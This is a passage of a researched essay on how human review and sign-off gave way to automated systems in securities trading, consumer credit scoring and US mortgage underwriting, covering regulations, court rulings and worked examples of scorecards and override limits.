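Knight had a form of human sign-off, the annual certificate under Rule 15c3-5, which its chief executive had signed in March 2012. Because of a drafting mistake he didn't notice, it stated only that Knight had "processes" for complying, not that its controls complied. Eight senior employees had signed supporting certificates, and the report containing them had a similar mistake. Even a correctly worded certificate would probably have changed little, since Knight's reviews had never considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. This looks like nominal review, though one certificate can't show that such checks almost never changed anything.

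The SEC thought a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the loss. It also faulted Knight for relying on a monitor that people had to watch, when the rule required controls that could block orders. Human judgement was useful before the market opened, when people had time to compare eight servers or read an e-mail. Once orders were going out at that speed, the SEC expected software to stop them. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, the first under the market access rule (SEC, 2013).

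### Human approval in the current rules

Rule 15c3-5 remains the main US rule on brokers' automated orders. Since 2017 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokers, has required the people mainly responsible for designing or significantly changing trading algorithms to register as securities traders. In futures, the CFTC proposed detailed rules for automated trading in 2015 but withdrew them in 2020. It then adopted broader principles that make exchanges responsible for preventing and limiting disruptions from electronic trading. None of these rules requires a person to approve individual orders.

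The European Union's rules, which have applied since January 2018, require human approval more explicitly. They define algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer determines details of an order, such as its timing or price, with limited or no human intervention. A person chosen by senior management must authorise a trading algorithm before the firm deploys or substantially updates it. The firm must test its systems, monitor trading in real time and be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders at once. If a strategy repeats more than a set number of times, the system must shut down until a designated member of staff restarts it.

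A rule like that would have required someone at Knight to authorise the July update, but that person could easily have approved good code without learning that it hadn't been installed on one server. The limit on repetition might have helped more.

European firms may also send an order that their own controls have blocked, but only in exceptional cases, after the risk department has examined it and a designated person has authorised it. The European rules do not require human sign-off for any other individual order.

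## Consumer credit scores and the loan officer's judgement

In consumer lending, loan officers usually reviewed applications only because the lender's own policy required it. Banks and finance companies could change that policy without asking a regulator, an exchange or a union. Credit scores, which estimate how likely an applicant is to repay based on how similar borrowers behaved in the past, gave them an alternative to the loan officer's judgement.

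A lender that bought a scoring system could keep its loan officers and still ask for their approval, while limiting how often they could override the score.

### How a scorecard works

The first scorecards were sheets of card printed with a table of points. A clerk asked a few questions, looked up the points for each answer and added them up. Poon (2007), in *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit*, writes that retail clerks in small towns had to do this without calculators, so the designers stuck to addition. An invented card might look like this:

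| Question | Points |
|---|---|
| Housing | Owner 40, tenant 20, other 10 |
| Time in current job | Over five years 40, one to five years 25, under one year 10 |
| Late payments on record | None 60, one 30, more than one 0 |

Management sets a cut-off of 100. Ms Carter is a tenant who has had the same job for three years and has never paid late, so she scores 20 + 25 + 60 = 105 and qualifies. Mr Doyle owns his home, but he started his job eight months ago and has one late payment. He scores 40 + 10 + 30 = 80 and does not qualify.

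To set the points, statisticians take a sample of past loans, sort them into good and bad, and look for applicants' answers that separate the two. Poon (2012), in *What Lenders See*, quotes an example that the retailer Montgomery Ward gave Congress. Home ownership is a useful separator if 90% of good accounts but only 20% of bad ones belong to homeowners, while an applicant's sex is no help if men hold 60% of the accounts in each group.

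Designers can scale the points so that a fixed number of them always changes the odds of repayment by the same factor. On this card, 20 points double the odds, and a score of *s* = 100 means that ten borrowers repay for every one who defaults:

$$\text{odds of repayment} = 10 \times 2^{(s-100)/20}$$

Mr Doyle's odds of repaying are therefore five to one, which means he has a one in six chance of default, while Ms Carter's chance of default is about 8%. The cut-off is a business choice. Lowering it to 80 would bring in more customers, and more of them would default.

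A loan officer may know something the scorecard leaves out. He might approve Mr Doyle despite his low score because the late payment happened during a stay in hospital. Lenders call this a low-side override. He might also refuse Ms Carter despite her passing score because she applied for three other loans that week, which is a high-side override. The lender's policy can limit the reasons for overrides, who may make them, and how many are allowed.

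### A limit on disagreement

Suppose this lender receives 1,000 applications a month. Its officers read every file and disagree with the scorecard on 150 of them. Management then lowers the number of overrides it allows.

| Overrides allowed | Decisions that match the score | Disagreements the officers can act on |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 850 | 150 of 150 |
| 10% of applications | 900 | 100 of 150 |
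| 5% | 950 | 50 of 150 |
| 1% | 990 | 10 of 150 |

The 1% limit raises the share of decisions that match the score from 85% to 99%, so officers can act on only one in fifteen of their disagreements with it. An officer still signs every file, and nobody has lost a job.

At that point the officers review in name only. Firm C, the invented lender, reached the same result gradually as its underwriters stopped reading files. In this case, each new limit is a company policy with a date and an author. The same figures could still come from gradual change without any limit, for instance if officers stopped overriding because each override meant an argument with a supervisor.

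A low limit on overrides also makes it harder to find out whether the officers' judgement had any value. Low-side overrides can test this. Suppose half of all overrides are approvals of people who, like Mr Doyle, score 80. The card predicts that one in six will default, but the officers choose well and only one in twelve does. With a 10% limit, they approve 600 such people a year, and the lender sees about 50 defaults instead of the predicted 100, a gap far too large to be luck. With a 1% limit, they approve 60, and about 5 default instead of 10. Luck alone would produce a result at least that good about one year in twenty. High-side overrides offer no such test, because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

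### Fair, Isaac's early scorecards

Bill Fair and Earl Isaac, two operations researchers, founded Fair, Isaac & Company in California in 1956. They wrote to fifty large lenders about credit scoring, and only American Investment, a St Louis finance company, replied. Fair, Isaac delivered its first scorecards in 1958 and by 1960 had a system for all 800 of the lender's offices. A few firms had built their own systems. The mail-order company Spiegel's, for example, reportedly had teams of women scoring customers with punch cards in the 1950s.

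Each early scorecard applied to one lender and cost about $32,000 to develop. Fair, Isaac's analysts photographed paper files in the lender's offices, and housewives coded them at home for a few cents a file. The scorecard largely reproduced the lender's past choices but sorted applicants more finely. A lender could use it to cut defaults without losing business, or to lend more at the same default rate.

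The card also shifted control within the company. Head office set the points and the cut-off, and a clerk hundreds of miles away added up the points. Poon regards scoring as a technology for automating a process, according to Data & Society's *What Lenders See*, and disputes the usual view of it as a way to predict how people will behave. On that reading, the loan officer's judgement passed to his own managers before computers took over the adding.

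### The Equal Credit Opportunity Act

Human judgement had a poor reputation in Congress by the 1970s. Witnesses at hearings described blanket rules that ignored an applicant's finances. One Chicago bank withdrew a line of credit from customers when they turned 63, and a card issuer in South Dakota refused anyone over 65. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibited lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and receipt of public assistance.

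Scorecards fitted awkwardly into this law. Representative Leonor Sullivan, who led the House subcommittee behind the bill, wanted lenders to judge applicants as individuals and not by the losses among a class of debtors, but scorecards were based on those losses. Montgomery Ward, which used 26 scorecards, replied that no single characteristic could get anyone approved or rejected. Credit card companies wanted the law to cover only decisions based "solely" on a protected trait. This limit would probably have exempted scorecards, since a score always combines several factors, but Congress did not exempt them.

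An official of the Federal Trade Commission testified that a large finance company had awarded seven points on a credit scorecard for being white, four for being of Spanish origin and none for being black. The company, Household Finance, replied that this was an experimental scorecard it had dropped in 1970. Earl Isaac had built two sets of scorecards for Household, one with race and one without, and found that they gave identical results. He took this as proof that race didn't matter. But as Poon points out, his sample contained only people whom Household had already accepted. If its staff had held black applicants to a higher standard, those they accepted could have repaid just as well as white customers, regardless of how the people Household refused would have repaid.

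Regulation B, the Federal Reserve's rules under the Act, defined a statistically sound scoring system. By the summary in Federal Reserve (2010), such a system must meet four conditions:

1. It uses data comparing creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants from a reasonable period.
2. Its purpose is to assess credit risk for a legitimate business reason, such as reducing bad debts.
3. Its developers built and validated it by accepted statistical methods.
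4. The lender revalidates it periodically by the same standards.

Failing any of these conditions doesn't make a system illegal, but it does make it "judgmental", the same category as a loan officer. *Credit scoring systems under Reg B*, from BankersOnline, a website for bank compliance staff, explains that the definition only determines whether the system may consider an applicant's age. A validated scorecard may use age to predict repayment, but it may not count being 62 or older against anyone. A loan officer has much less freedom to consider age.

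### Did Regulation B open scoring or ratify it?

The test is better described as ratifying credit scoring in general than as first permitting it, because lenders had used scorecards since 1958 and no federal law had required a person to judge applications. Scoring was still a minority practice, though. In 1978 Bill Fair told a Senate subcommittee that lenders made 20 to 30% of their credit decisions with the help of a scoring system. He was selling such systems, so the figure may be too high. The test approved one factor, age, in a method that large lenders already used but most others didn't.

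The law's indirect effect was probably larger. Congress wanted regulators to apply an "effects test" borrowed from employment law. As David Hsia, a lawyer on the Federal Reserve's staff, described the test, a claimant first shows that a lending practice hurts a protected group. The lender may answer that the practice predicts who will repay. The claimant can still win by pointing to another practice that would serve the lender equally well and do less harm.

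A lender with a scorecard had the statistics for the second step, while one that relied on its officers' experience might have had nothing. In 1976 the American Bankers Association's magazine, *Banking*, told banks with many consumer loans that if they didn't use scoring, they "had better start doing so – fast, and well". Robert Sanderson, who worked at Fair, Isaac at the time, told Poon that the Act had pushed reluctant lenders into scoring because scoring let them show they were consistent. He isn't a neutral witness, but *Banking* gave much the same reason at the time.

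### How bureau scores spread

The best-known American credit score didn't have to pass the test in Regulation B, because the scores sold by credit bureaus, the companies that collect borrowers' payment records, leave out age. BankersOnline's *When You Use Credit Scores* attributes the growth of bureau scores partly to this omission.

Poon describes in detail how credit scores spread. In the late 1970s a client suggested that Fair, Isaac build a scorecard from bureau records alone. The result, PreScore, helped banks decide whom to send unsolicited credit card offers. Banks had previously chosen names for these mailings using rigid lists of disqualifying facts, so PreScore didn't replace loan officers in this work. But a growing share of credit began with a mailing, and the bank made these offers before anyone had read an application.

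Fair, Isaac then began to sell individual scores, calculated inside each bureau from a general model. It wasn't the first company to do this. The bureaus were reluctant, but Fair, Isaac's salespeople persuaded large lenders to ask for the scores, and the lenders told the bureaus they would take their business elsewhere if they couldn't get them. One bureau, TRW, tried to withdraw from contract negotiations at the last minute but came back after clients threatened to leave. By 1991 all three national bureaus offered a Fair, Isaac score. The company had also scaled the three versions so that a given number meant the same risk at each bureau, which made it easy for lenders to switch bureaus.

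Credit scoring spread through separate decisions that can be dated. Each bureau signed a contract, and each lender decided to buy scores and set a cut-off. Nobody decided for American lending as a whole that a score should outweigh an officer's opinion. TRW tried to refuse, but one refusal could achieve little once enough of its customers wanted the product. *From New Deal institutions to capital markets* (Poon, 2009) describes the score's later move into mortgages as a "gradual, sequential and material movement", although that move began with a 1995 decision by Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored buyer of mortgages.

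The sociologist Donncha Marron puts more weight on the state, arguing that equal-credit legislation gave scoring official approval. Economists have offered a third explanation, that competition would have pushed lenders towards statistical methods anyway. Poon rejects both as too simple. She objects that Marron relied mainly on the text of the Act and Regulation B, while the record of the hearings shows that legislators refused to favour any method. A national commission that praised scoring in 1972 also opposed making it compulsory, because small lenders couldn't afford it. She responds to the economists that high costs kept many lenders from adopting scoring on their own.

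Poon and Marron disagree less than they seem to, since Poon also concludes that the Act gave lenders a strong reason to buy scorecards. Her evidence is also biased, because much of it comes from interviews with former Fair, Isaac employees, who would naturally remember persistence and salesmanship as decisive. The contracts with the bureaus are stronger evidence for her view that scores spread through many separate adoptions.

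### Pressure against overrides

In the United States, regulators gave lenders a reason to restrict loan officers' overrides of credit scores. In May 1997 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, listed "excessive overrides" among its concerns in *Credit Scoring Models*. In a news release the same day, the OCC (1997) warned that too many overrides could undermine a scoring model's integrity. American Banker's *OCC Bulletin Cautions Bankers About Applying Credit Scoring Models* quoted a second reason, that a bank which overrides often may not apply its criteria uniformly to all applicants.

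The concern was reasonable, because an officer who makes exceptions for people he likes can discriminate without a written rule that does so. But the OCC's position also made it safer for a bank to leave loan officers out of the decision. According to the guidance that Poon quotes, if the score is the only basis for a decision, two applicants with different scores are not "similarly situated", so treating them differently isn't disparate treatment. A bank that let its officers add their own judgement gave up some of that protection.

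How far banks reduced overrides is uncertain. According to a rumour among bankers, examiners would look for discrimination if a bank's override rate exceeded 10%. BankersOnline told a reader who asked that this was "the word on the street" and appeared nowhere in the written examination procedures. Even if the rumour was accurate, 10% was a ceiling, not the rate at which officers overrode scores. The OCC's warning suggests that officers at some banks were still overriding scores fairly often in 1997. If a bank adopted 10% as its limit, the officers in the example above could still have acted on two-thirds of their disagreements, so the rumour alone is poor evidence that review had become nominal.

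A German court case provides more direct evidence. The court found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the applicant had an insufficient score from SCHUFA, a large German credit agency. This is close to nominal review for people with low scores. However, the finding is a court's description, not a count of files, and it doesn't show how often banks turned down people with good scores. A bank that read every file carefully might also refuse nearly everyone with a very low score.

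### The SCHUFA ruling

The case began when a lender refused a consumer credit because of a SCHUFA score. The consumer asked SCHUFA to explain the logic behind the score and to erase data. The dispute reached the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how to apply Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

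Article 22 restricts decisions about people that software makes alone. It applies only when there is a decision about an individual, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Clearly, refusing a loan was significant enough and SCHUFA's computers produced the score automatically. But SCHUFA argued that it made no decision, because the lender decided what to do with the score (National Law Review, *CJEU Rules GDPR Prohibition on Automated Decision-Making Applies to Credit Scoring*).

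If SCHUFA had won, applicants could have been left with no one to question. The agency could have said that it only calculated the score, and the bank could have pointed to the employee who signed the refusal, even though that employee might not have known how SCHUFA calculated it.

In *OQ v Land Hessen*, decided on 7 December 2023, the CJEU rejected SCHUFA's argument. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. The law can therefore treat the agency's calculation as the decision even if a loan officer still has to approve every loan.

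The phrase "draws strongly" is vague, and the court didn't set a percentage. The same score could be a decision when one bank uses it and only an input when another does. A credit agency may not know how much weight its customers give to its scores. The number of overrides is an imperfect guide to that weight, since a low number is as ambiguous here as it was at Firm C.

The ruling did not ban credit scoring. Article 22 allows automated decisions with the person's explicit consent, where a contract requires them, or where national law authorises them with suitable safeguards. Heuking's *ECJ rules on Schufa scoring* (2023) explains that the CJEU sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

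The European and American rules therefore give lenders opposite incentives. A US bank risked questions from its examiners if its officers often departed from the score, whereas in the EU, Article 22 applies when lenders hardly ever depart from it.

### The right to an explanation

The SCHUFA ruling didn't settle how much an applicant may learn about an automated decision. The CJEU took up that question in a case from Austria, where a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet broke the GDPR by failing to give the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved".

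On 27 February 2025 the court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation that would let them understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The description must also be concise and intelligible, so handing over a formula would hardly be enough.

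For Mr Doyle, a useful explanation might be that he missed the cut-off by 20 points, and that either a clean payment record or five more years in his job would have added 30. He could then show that the late payment was the bank's mistake. But he would have to do this himself after the refusal, because the right to an explanation doesn't require anyone to read his file beforehand.

### The 2025 Act in the United Kingdom

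The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's restriction on automated decisions after leaving the EU, but has now relaxed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act received Royal Assent on 19 June 2025, and its main changes to data protection law, including section 80 on automated decision-making, came into force on 5 February 2026, according to DLA Piper's *UK commencement of the data protection provisions* (2026).

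The old rule generally prohibited software from making significant decisions alone, with some exceptions. The new rule keeps that prohibition only for decisions that rely wholly or partly on special category data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. Lewis Silkin's *UK data reform becomes reality* (2026) calls the approach to other decisions "permission but with safeguards". A British lender can now let software refuse loans based on ordinary financial records without needing an exception. It must tell applicants about such decisions and let them make their case, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene.

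The Act can be traced to a specific date and author, and Parliament could have rejected it. But it was only partly responsible for allowing automation, because lenders could already automate some decisions under the exception for contracts. For lenders already doing so, the Act mostly ratified their existing practice.

It also addresses nominal review by treating a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". A lender is therefore still subject to the rules if an officer signs every file but merely copies the score. Those rules are now less strict, though, and for most loans they only require the lender to provide the safeguards.

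One of those safeguards provides human review, but only for applicants who ask. Suppose the hypothetical lender above ends its officers' review, and its software refuses 400 of 1,000 applicants a month. If 2% of those refused ask for human review, a person reads eight files a month, down from the 1,000 that officers used to read.

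## Automated mortgage underwriting and the 1998 federal rule

A consumer lender could stop requiring its loan officers' approval by changing its own policy, but a mortgage lender that wanted to sell or insure a loan also had to satisfy the buyer or insurer. The largest buyers are Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that Congress set up to buy mortgages from lenders. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), part of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), insures lenders against losses when borrowers default.

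Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published guidelines for the loans they would buy, but FHA's requirements were federal regulations. One required an underwriter to sign a certification that he or she had personally reviewed the borrower's credit application. In 1998 HUD let a software rating replace that review, which was the most explicit removal of a human signature in these histories.

### Underwriting by hand

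An underwriter began with fixed limits on the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, and on the borrower's monthly debt payments relative to monthly income. The usual limit on this debt-to-income ratio was 36%, so a household earning $4,000 a month could owe up to $1,440 a month on its mortgage, car loan and other debts combined.

*Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015* (Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, 2019) explains that an underwriter's decision was easy if an application met every limit. If it didn't, the underwriter had to judge whether, for example, a large down payment made up for a high debt ratio. Mortgage defaults are rare, so few underwriters saw enough of them to learn which of these trade-offs were sound.

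From 1993, Countrywide, a large lender, used an automated underwriting system that followed rules its developers had drawn up by observing expert underwriters. The system made decisions faster and more consistent, but there was no reason to expect them to be better than the experts' own.

### Loan Prospector and Desktop Underwriter

Freddie Mac instead built its system, Loan Prospector, by studying which mortgages had gone bad. It tested the system with a few lenders in 1994 and began selling it on 14 February 1995. Freddie Mac (2002) calls it the first statistically based automated underwriting service for home loans, although PMI, a mortgage insurer, had been developing a statistical system since the 1980s.

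A lender or broker typed in details of the borrower's credit, the loan and the property. Loan Prospector compared them with the record of similar loans and returned a rating within minutes. "Accept" meant that Freddie Mac would buy the loan without further analysis. "Caution", or "refer" for government-backed loans, meant that a person had to underwrite the loan, so the system didn't refuse anyone outright.

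Freddie Mac kept Loan Prospector's formula secret, but it also gave underwriters a one-page worksheet from the same research. The worksheet was a scorecard in which points counted against the borrower, and a loan passed with 15 or fewer. Foote and colleagues work through some hypothetical loans, including these two, both for 90% of the value of the house:

| | Loan A | Loan B |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score | Over 790: −16 points | 640: +17 points |
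| Debt-to-income ratio | Over 50.5%: +30 points | Below 32.6%: 0 points |
| Total | 14, passes | 17, fails |

Under the old 36% ceiling, Loan A would have needed an exception and Loan B would have met the limit. The worksheet reversed the two results because credit scores predicted default well and debt ratios added little. Foote and colleagues think this makes sense, since people usually default after losing income. A borrower who loses a job can't pay, even if the ratio was low when the loan began.

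In July 1995 Freddie Mac wrote to its lenders asking them to use credit scores in manual underwriting too. Applicants who scored above 660 needed only a basic review, those between 620 and 660 a fuller one, and those below 620 a particularly detailed one. People still made every decision, but the score now guided how closely they examined each application. Ann Schnare, a Freddie Mac executive, said in American Banker's *Freddie Mac Exec Details Evolution of Credit Scoring* that the company was the first major player to recommend this. Fannie Mae recommended the same cut-offs within a few months.

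Fannie Mae's system, Desktop Underwriter, also came out in 1995. At first it mostly applied Fannie Mae's existing manual guidelines by computer, and it adopted statistical rules like Loan Prospector's only around 1997. For about two years, the two largest buyers of mortgages had automated the same job in different ways, which later let economists compare the two approaches.

### Underwriters against the software

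Freddie Mac had an unusual chance to test its underwriters after it bought about 1,000 loans from one lender under a programme for lower-income buyers. Its quality inspectors then found that the loans fell outside its guidelines. Staff scored 700 of them with the worksheet in a few hours, while underwriters took six months to re-examine all 1,000. Both methods approved about half.

Over the first three years, the foreclosure rate among loans that the worksheet rejected was almost three times the rate among those it passed. Loans that the underwriters rejected did about as well as those they approved. Freddie Mac later ran two versions of Loan Prospector on the same loans:

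| Who rated the loans | Share accepted | Rate of 90-day delinquency among accepted loans (whole sample = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Underwriters | 51.6% | 1.04 |
| Loan Prospector, 1995 version | 44.8% | About 0.2 |
| Loan Prospector, 2000 version | Over 87% | 0.70 |

The underwriters and the 1995 version disagreed about 48% of the loans, roughly as often as two people tossing coins would.

The test was somewhat unfair to the underwriters, however, because a lender had already approved every loan in the sample. If human underwriters are good at spotting the worst applications, they had rejected most of those before the test began. Freddie Mac was also testing its own product. Even so, somebody had to judge these loans, and six months of work by experienced staff added almost nothing. The 2000 version also accepted far more loans than the underwriters did, and those loans still performed better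 than the ones the underwriters accepted.

### Why lenders switched

An "accept" gave a lender a buyer for the loan within minutes. It often meant less paperwork, and a lender could handle a rush of refinancing without finding more underwriters. It probably also reduced the risk of having to buy a loan back. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac can make a lender do this if the loan broke their guidelines, but a lender with an "accept" no longer had to defend its own underwriter's judgement of the borrower's credit. The lender could also approve customers it would previously have refused. Foote and colleagues quote a 1996 article by Peter Mahoney and Peter Zorn about Louise Beyler, a self-employed woman in Georgia who earned $19,000 a year. Her mortgage payments would take nearly 45% of her income, but with automated underwriting her loan was approved in three days.

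*Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) puts the cost of a Loan Prospector approval at about $400 in November 1995. One lender told a trade magazine, "We love LP, but it's still not cost-effective." Neither company accepted the other's ratings, so a lender that wanted to compare offers had to pay for both systems.

Lenders adopted the systems gradually until a refinancing boom in 1998. The evaluation counts below come from Freddie Mac, and the shares come from the two companies' annual reports, as collected by Johnson and Tzur-Ilan.

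| Year | Loan Prospector evaluations | Freddie Mac purchases rated by Loan Prospector | Fannie Mae purchases rated by Desktop Underwriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 38,248 | – | – |
| 1996 | 203,424 | – | – |
| 1997 | 528,809 | – | – |
| 1998 | 2.07 million | 36% | 22% |
| 1999 | 3.03 million | 50% | 39% |
| 2000 | 3.80 million | 56% | 56% |
| 2001 | 7.38 million | 62% | 59% |

By 7 June 2002 Loan Prospector had evaluated 20 million loans, about 3 million of them since the start of that year. These counts exaggerate how fast people dropped out of the process. Evaluations nearly doubled between 2000 and 2001, but the share of Freddie Mac's purchases that went through the system rose by only six percentage points. The rest of the increase must have come from a busier market and from loans Freddie Mac didn't buy. But the shares leave out loans that some large lenders, by agreement with the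 two companies, rated with other automated systems.

In February 1995, Freddie Mac decided to accept a software rating in place of an underwriter's judgement for these loans. This was a first step, and lenders then took about six years to bring the share to 60%.

### The signature on an FHA loan

FHA had allowed lenders to use underwriting software since at least 1995, but an underwriter still had to review and certify every loan. In 1996, FHA set up a procedure for approving particular systems. HUD's *Single Family Loan Production* (1998), a letter to lenders dated 27 February, announced that Loan Prospector had been approved and that lenders could use it for FHA loans from 2 March.

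The regulation still required the underwriter's certificate, so HUD promised to waive this requirement until it could amend the regulation. HUD's *Single Family Mortgage Insurance; Electronic Underwriting* (1998), an interim rule published on 29 May and effective on 29 June, made the change. If an approved system had rated the application an acceptable risk, the underwriter no longer had to certify that they had personally reviewed the borrower's credit.

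Suppose Ms Carter, the tenant from the consumer credit example, applied for an FHA mortgage in January 1998. An underwriter would have read her credit application and the lender's worksheets, checked the appraisal of the house, and signed a certificate covering both. If she had applied that July to a lender with Loan Prospector, the process would have depended on the rating:

| Task | January 1998 | July 1998, "accept" | July 1998, "refer" |
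|---|---|---|---|
| Judge her credit and ability to repay | Underwriter | Loan Prospector | Underwriter |
| Review the appraisal | Underwriter | Underwriter | Underwriter |
| Answer for the accuracy of the data | Lender | Lender | Lender |
| Identification number on the credit worksheet | Underwriter's | Loan Prospector's | Underwriter's |

The last row shows that the software took the human underwriter's place even on the credit worksheet. FHA identified underwriters by number, and it assigned Loan Prospector its own number for use there.

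The rule removed about half of what the old certificate covered, because an underwriter still had to look at the house. It also applied only to approvals, so if the software didn't accept Ms Carter, a person had to consider her application in full. A consumer lender using a scorecard, by contrast, could turn someone away without anyone reading the file.

HUD skipped the usual public consultation, arguing that it was unnecessary because the software would not automatically deny anyone, and that delay would keep lenders from saving money. The public could comment only after the rule was published, and the rule took effect a month before the comment deadline. HUD's argument covers applicants' interests reasonably well but leaves out the risk to FHA's insurance fund, which would bear the loss if the software accepted people who couldn't repay.

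HUD received one comment on the interim rule, from an underwriter who thought that a qualified person should still sign off on each loan, and who worried about mistakes in the information and judgement calls on repairs. HUD replied in the final rule, *Single Family Mortgage Insurance; Electronic Underwriting* (10 October 2000), that the lender must still sign for the accuracy of the data and that an underwriter would still decide about repairs. It made the interim rule permanent with the wording unchanged. By then it had also approved Desktop Underwriter and a system from PMI.

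HUD could have refused at several points between 1996 and 2000, but it's hard to see who else could have. The White House budget office reviewed the interim rule. Lenders didn't have to use the software, but one lender's refusal would have preserved human review only for its own loans. The February letter, and then the rule, introduced the change for FHA loans. In the mortgage market as a whole, the decision was closer to ratifying existing practice, because lenders had been selling loans to Freddie Mac on the same basis for three years.

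Because of the waiver, dating the change from the Federal Register alone would place it about three months too late. That difference hardly matters over a decade, but it shows that even a very well-documented removal of sign-off can begin in a letter to lenders before it appears in the law.

### FHA's own scorecard

Under the 1998 rule, FHA set the score needed for an "accept" and could check how accepted loans performed, but it relied on formulas that only the developers of the underwriting systems knew. HUD therefore spent four years building its own scorecard, TOTAL (Technology Open to Approved Lenders). TOTAL is an equation that runs inside other companies' underwriting systems, including Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's.

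HUD's *FHA TOTAL Mortgage Scorecard* (2003), another interim rule issued without prior consultation, set the conditions for using the scorecard. Lenders had to underwrite by hand every loan it rated "refer" and could not reject an applicant because of that rating. HUD's *FHA's TOTAL Mortgage Scorecard Deployment* (2004) limited reduced paperwork to loans scored by TOTAL from 1 May 2004. HUD's *FHA TOTAL Mortgage Scorecard* (2004) made the interim rule final in November.

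This gave FHA more control over the software without bringing back the underwriter's credit review. Under the 2003 rule, TOTAL is no substitute for the lender's "reasonable consideration of risk and credit worthiness", and the lender alone is responsible for the decision. But the rule also excuses the underwriter from reviewing the credit application of anyone TOTAL accepts, so the lender is responsible for a judgement that none of its staff has to make.

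The current policy has the same tension. According to HUD's *TOTAL Scorecard* page, as it stood in June 2026, a lender may not accept or deny a loan "based solely on an assessment generated by TOTAL". But according to the same page, "accept" means FHA will insure the loan without a manual underwriting review, unless its handbook requires the lender to downgrade the rating to "refer". These statements are compatible because the lender of an accepted loan must still follow the handbook's underwriting rules, make sure the data are right and have the appraisal reviewed. Those checks can stop a loan, so they aren't necessarily a formality, but they mostly test whether the rating rests on correct information. Nobody has to judge independently whether the borrower is a good risk.

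In 1998 and 2003 HUD stressed that lenders didn't have to use the scoring software. Now they must run every FHA loan through TOTAL, except loans that a buyer takes over from the seller and some simplified refinancings. Less than thirty years ago, a person had to review the credit on every FHA loan, but that review is now required only when the software or the handbook calls for it.

### Effects on lending and house prices

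Automated underwriting changed more than who did the work. Foote and colleagues looked for its effects in the relationship between borrowers' incomes and the size of their mortgages:

$$\log D_{it} = \alpha_t + \beta_t \log I_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here *D* is the size of a new mortgage and *I* is the income of borrower *i* in year *t*. If *β* is 0.5, a borrower with 10% more income takes out a mortgage about 5% larger. When lenders relax their limits on debt relative to income, people with lower incomes can borrow more, and *β* falls.

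*β* fell through the 1990s and then roughly levelled off, both in lenders' reports to the government and in a national housing survey. Because incomes on mortgage applications can be exaggerated, Foote and colleagues corrected the lenders' data using the typical income of the neighbourhood. They conclude that technology loosened lending standards in the 1990s. Young people with some college education benefited most, because their incomes were still low but likely to rise. The researchers attribute the housing boom of the 2000s mainly to a widespread belief that house prices would keep going up.

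Johnson and Tzur-Ilan compare lenders that adopted Loan Prospector from the start with lenders that adopted Desktop Underwriter, before and after 1994. Both groups had automated, but early on only the Loan Prospector lenders had new rules. Lenders seem to have chosen a system mainly according to which company already bought most of their loans, so the choice probably had little to do with local house prices.

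With Loan Prospector, the share of loans larger than 2.5 times the borrower's income rose by about 2 percentage points, from 22%. The average loan grew by 5% of income, or $2,000 for someone earning $40,000. By 1996, house prices were about 1.8% higher where the early Loan Prospector lenders had a market share 4.4 percentage points higher.

Desktop Underwriter shortened the time from application to closing by about three days, nearly as much as Loan Prospector did. But Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found that its early adoption had no detectable effect on house prices when they compared its users with similar lenders that had adopted neither system. Applying the old rules by computer thus saved a little time, while the new rules changed how much people could borrow. The software kept those new rules secret, so lenders learned how far the limits had moved mostly by seeing which loans it accepted.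 Johnson and Tzur-Ilan cite a 1996 report of approvals with debt-to-income ratios as high as 72%, twice the old ceiling.

The two studies disagree about who gained and whether national house prices rose as a result. Foote and colleagues find that lending expanded mainly for people whose current incomes were low. According to Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, Foote and colleagues also conclude that the technology had no material effect on prices, partly because prices didn't rise faster in poorer areas and partly because they assume lenders adopted it at once. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan reply that adoption was gradual and that borrowing grew at all income levels, so prices needn't have risen faster in poorer areas.

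The evidence for that second point is weak. Their estimates by income group are so imprecise that the increase in large loans could have been twice as big for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. The evidence for an effect on local prices is stronger, since the effect doesn't appear when they run the same test on similar lenders without the software. They calculate that the spread of the systems could explain a 16% rise in national house prices between 1993 and 2005. That figure assumes that what happened around a couple of dozen early adopters would happen everywhere, and they warn that it depends on strong assumptions.

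The study also found that house prices in two counties moved together slightly more after 1994 if lenders in both had adopted Loan Prospector early. This matters for risk models because a flaw in a shared system affects every lender that uses it, whereas thousands of underwriters make different mistakes. In 2001 Freddie Mac adjusted Loan Prospector to accept more loans and expected about 1.5 million borrowers to benefit over five years. That adjustment was also a decision with a specific date, and it reduced human review at thousands of lenders without changing any rule about who had to review what.

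Johnson and Tzur-Ilan estimate that lenders used Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's software to underwrite about two-thirds of US mortgages made in 2023. This estimate counts loans that went through the software, whether or not a person also reviewed them. In 2018 and 2019, loans that lenders made even though the software hadn't approved them took about six days longer to close than loans underwritten without the software, perhaps because a person then had to underwrite them.

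### Riskier loans go back to people

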